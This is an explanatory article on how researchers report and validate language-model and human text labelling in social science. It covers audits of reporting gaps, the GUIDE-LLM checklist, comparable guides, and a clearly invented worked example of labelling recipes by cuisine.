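Readers can judge a set of labels only if they know how the researchers made and checked them, and many papers leave this out. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers, from eight leading journals, in which researchers used language models to measure social concepts, usually by labelling texts. Of the 50 measurement tasks in these papers, eight had no reported validation and 29 had no definition of the concept. In one, the prompt asked whether posts were "offensive" without defining the word. Only four papers described how the researchers converted the model's answers into labels.

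### Missing details about human coders

Papers on human annotation have similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audits natural language processing research from 2018 to 2025. The team searched papers from the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of each annotation task, which yielded 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

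To test the model, 12 people coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers, with at least two people per paper. The average alpha across categories was 0.585 between people and 0.606 between the model and the final labels, which the people had settled by discussion. Against the people's original labels, the model's alpha was 0.602, but its raw agreement was 74.8%, compared with 79.2% between people. The model seems to be about as reliable as a person at this coding, although neither is reliable enough to trust for every detail of a single paper.

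| Detail in the paper | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that readers can obtain | 20% | 40% |
| Coder training | 13% | 21% |
| Coders' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Coders' country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| Coders' country of origin | 0.5% | 3% |
| An agreement statistic | 34% | 42% |

Over the whole period, papers mentioned coder training for 18.7% of tasks and language proficiency for 24.0%, and made their guidelines available for 34.1%. The last row of the table is calculated from counts in the paper's appendix. Some tasks had no agreement statistic because they had only one coder.

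Kunilovskaya and colleagues give a much higher figure, 86.5%, for coders' expertise, but this includes tasks that Gemini judged to need no special knowledge, which were 40% of the total. Papers described the coders' expertise for only about 47% of tasks. The difference matters for cultural labels, because sorting dishes by region can look like a general-knowledge task to someone who doesn't know the food.

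The figure for country of origin is rough, since the people testing the method disagreed about that detail on 11% of tasks, but it would have to be many times too low for most papers to be reporting it. The search terms probably favoured papers that say more about annotation, so the true rates may be lower, but some researchers may have trained their coders without mentioning it.

In 2022, ACL venues introduced a checklist that covers annotation. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. This is a reason not to expect too much from checklists alone, although other things changed at the same time, so the checklist may still have had an effect.

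### GUIDE-LLM and other guides

GUIDE-LLM is a checklist for reporting how researchers used language models in behavioural and social science. A panel of 80 researchers from fields such as psychology, political science and economics developed it through a two-round Delphi process, in which experts respond to proposals, see the group's responses and respond again. Every item received more than two-thirds of the votes, according to *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), a March announcement from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. In July, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an article introducing the checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). At least one later paper, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), includes the checklist.

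It has 14 core items and eight optional ones. Two core items cover what the model did and how closely people supervised it. Five cover the model's exact version, how the researchers accessed it, its settings, any customisation and whether it retained information from earlier sessions. Two cover the prompt and any system-wide instructions. The other five core items cover personal data, human validation, processing of the outputs, shared code and financial ties to AI companies.

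The checklist's validation item is the most relevant to labelling. Researchers should describe who checked the model's outputs, what expertise they had, whether they worked independently, how the outputs were selected and how disagreements were resolved. With more than one reviewer, they should also give a statistic such as kappa or alpha. But researchers may answer "No" or "N/A", and the item on whether the model works differently across groups or languages is optional. The checklist has no separate items for the codebook, confidence intervals or results by category. A researcher could therefore complete the checklist without reporting that a model had missed half the Tunisian recipes in a dataset.

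Törnberg's best practices were an early attempt to set standards for model-assisted labelling. *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025) is a later guide for communication researchers. Both guides, like GUIDE-LLM, call for reporting the exact model version, full prompt, settings and a comparison with human labels. Their main difference from GUIDE-LLM is that they also recommend how to do the work.

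| | Törnberg | Kravets-Meinke and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Open, on the researchers' own computers if possible | Open | Any, with an optional explanation |
| Disagreements between coders | Discuss them while developing the codebook | For reference labels, take a majority vote of an odd number of independent coders | Report how reviewers resolved them |
| Validation sample | At least 20–30 items per category | 100–1,250 random items | Report how it was selected |
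| Several languages or cultures | Validate each one separately | Check that the model handles the language | Optional item on bias |

Kravets-Meinke and colleagues mention a common rule of validating 1–20% of the collection, but the precision of the resulting estimates depends on the number of items validated and hardly at all on their share of the collection. They also cite a recommendation to include at least two items from the rarest category. With two items, a model's measured recall for that category can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Törnberg's minimum is better, but it is only about half of the 50 items per category suggested earlier.

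Törnberg and Kravets-Meinke et al. both advise against giving the model the coders' instructions unchanged, because models work better with a different format. Researchers who follow this advice should publish both versions of the instructions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the coders and the model followed the same rules.

Zupic's guide recommends using software that automatically logs each prompt with the time, model version and settings. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* (Carlson and Burbano, 2024) recommends repeating the analysis with different prompts.

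None of these guides was written for cultural labels. Törnberg's comes closest, with an example in which a minority makes up 10% of the data and a biased model mislabels 30% of those items. These errors add only three percentage points to the overall error rate, an increase many researchers would accept. But none of the guides calls for reporting the coders' ties to each culture or separate results for each level of a nested scheme.

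### What to report

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of use | "ChatGPT" can refer to many models, and providers sometimes change a model without notice |
| Full prompt, including system instructions | Small changes in wording can change the labels |
| Settings, batch size, number of runs and voting rule | Another researcher needs them to repeat the labelling |
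| Codebook | "Tunisian" could describe where a dish was invented or where people eat it |
| Abstention rule, with counts of abstentions, refusals and invalid answers | Leaving out hard items can raise agreement |
| Coders' number, training and ties to each culture | Outsiders may make the same mistakes as the model |
| Size of the sample and how the researcher drew it | Agreement in a balanced sample may not hold for the collection |
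| Human–human and human–model agreement, with intervals | A kappa of 0.70 is good if people reach 0.70, but poor if they reach 0.90 |
| Results for each culture and level, with counts | A good average can hide failure on a small category |
| Corrections to the totals | Raw and corrected shares can differ greatly |
| Each coder's label and the model's label for every sampled item | Readers can recalculate the results and resolve inconsistencies, such as INCLUDE-2.0's mismatched figures |

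Researchers should copy the model version from a log instead of typing it from memory. Even the example version name in LMU's announcement, "gpt-4o-2024-11-2", seems to be missing a final zero.

Studies also need a clear rule for handling refusals. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded data that triggered a content filter, and another that reran the model until it gave a number. Either approach could bias the results if the model refuses texts from some cultures more often than others. Reporting refusals by culture would show whether they were uneven.

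Researchers should also state where each coder grew up, where they have lived and for how long, which languages they speak and what experience they have with the material.

### A one-line claim and a fuller statement

Suppose a researcher has a model label 12,000 recipes from community cookbooks as Italian, Moroccan or Tunisian. A typical paper might report only that the model showed "substantial agreement with human annotators (kappa 0.73)". Here is a fuller statement about the same invented dataset:

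> The open model ExampleLM-27B (version 2026-09-14) labelled 12,000 recipes on 5–7 October 2026. It ran on the project's own server at temperature 0, with one recipe per prompt and one run per recipe. The codebook defines cuisine by the tradition a dish comes from, wherever the cook lives. Coders and the model could answer "cannot tell" when a recipe gave too little information, and the model produced no refusals or invalid answers. The appendix contains the codebook, full prompt and remaining settings. After the researcher finalised the prompt, three paid coders labelled a simple random sample of 400 recipes. One grew up in Italy, one in Morocco and one in Tunisia, and each regularly cooks food from that country. They practised on 50 other recipes, then worked separately without seeing the model's labels. Average kappa was 0.77 between two coders (95% interval 0.73–0.82) and 0.70 between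 a coder and the model (0.65–0.75), a difference of 0.07 (0.02–0.12). Against the coders' majority label, the model's kappa was 0.73, or 0.83 after merging Moroccan and Tunisian into "North African". On the 162 recipes that both the majority and the model placed in North Africa, kappa for Moroccan against Tunisian was 0.56. The model correctly labelled 95% of the Italian recipes, 88% of the Moroccan ones and 47% of the Tunisian ones (28 of 60, interval 35–59%). It labelled 8.5% of the collection Tunisian, and correcting this with the sample gives 15% (12–18%). The individual Tunisian labels are not accurate enough to use without review. The data file contains all labels from the coders and the model.

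The statement would also include a table of counts, from which readers can calculate the 0.73 and the results for each cuisine:

| Coders' majority label | Model: Italian | Model: Moroccan | Model: Tunisian | Model: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 190 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 200 |
| Moroccan | 6 | 106 | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| Tunisian | 6 | 24 | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| Cannot tell | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
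| Total | 208 | 138 | 34 | 20 | 400 |

The one-line claim is accurate, but it omits that the model labelled 24 of the 60 Tunisian recipes Moroccan and that the coders agreed with each other more than with the model. "Substantial" comes from Landis and Koch's arbitrary scale and adds no information to the number. Someone could reasonably use these labels to compare Italian with North African food, but a count of Tunisian recipes would find little more than half of them without the correction.

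The fuller statement also shows that only one coder grew up with Tunisian food, so the other two could outvote that person on Tunisian recipes. Because the individual labels are available, a reader can calculate how well the model agrees with that coder alone.

### Privacy and people's origins

Releasing individual labels can identify the coders. If there is only one coder from each country, anyone who knows the team could work out who gave which label. The researcher should get the coders' consent beforehand, or describe their backgrounds only as a group. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that calls for better reporting shouldn't lead researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need.

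The risk is greater when labels describe the people who wrote the texts. A label for dialect or native language can suggest a writer's ethnic origin, a category of data that EU law specially protects, even after the writer's name is removed. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing codebook labels that describe the text ("written in Egyptian Arabic") instead of the writer ("Egyptian").

Törnberg recommends getting consent to analyse personal data with a language model, removing identifying details before sending it to an outside company, and sending only what the task requires. He points out that people who post publicly may not have considered how much a model can infer from their words. Under GUIDE-LLM, researchers should report where the data was stored and whether the provider could keep it. Running an open model on the project's own computers avoids sending the texts to a provider.

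Removing place names and other personal details can also remove clues that the model needs. Researchers should therefore validate the model on the texts in the form it will receive.

Publishing the texts later creates another risk, because readers may be able to find the author of a quoted post with a search engine. Depending on the material, the researcher could release labels without texts, publish only totals for small groups, or give the full data only to approved researchers. The researcher should report which option they chose and why.

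### When a model is withdrawn

Companies often withdraw older models, and Kravets-Meinke and colleagues cite evidence that apparently the same model gave different results only weeks apart. Researchers can download and archive an open model, which is one of the main reasons that Törnberg, like Kravets-Meinke and colleagues, recommends using one. If only a closed model is good enough, the researcher should save its raw answers, along with the prompts, settings and logs, while the model is still available.

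The existing labels remain usable after the model is no longer available, and readers can still check them against the human labels. But nobody can label new recipes with the same model, and its replacement is a new coder that needs its own validation. The researcher can run the new model on the original validation sample and compare its labels with those from the human coders and the old model.

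If a replacement model is good enough, the researcher should use it to relabel the whole collection. Suppose the old model found 47% of Tunisian recipes and the new one finds 80%. If the new model labels only the latest cookbooks, Tunisian cooking will seem to have become much more popular in the year of the switch. If relabelling everything costs too much, the researcher should validate and correct each model's part of the collection separately.

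Publishing the validation labels can make them less useful for testing later models, which may have been trained on them. Törnberg advises against validating on public datasets for this reason. A researcher can keep some of the human labels private to test a replacement model, then release them when the project ends.

If records have been lost, the paper should say so. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a literature review, discloses that it lacks complete records of its model versions and prompts. It also notes that agreement between two model readings is not human intercoder reliability. To avoid gaps in the records, GUIDE-LLM's instructions recommend completing the checklist during the project instead of at the end.
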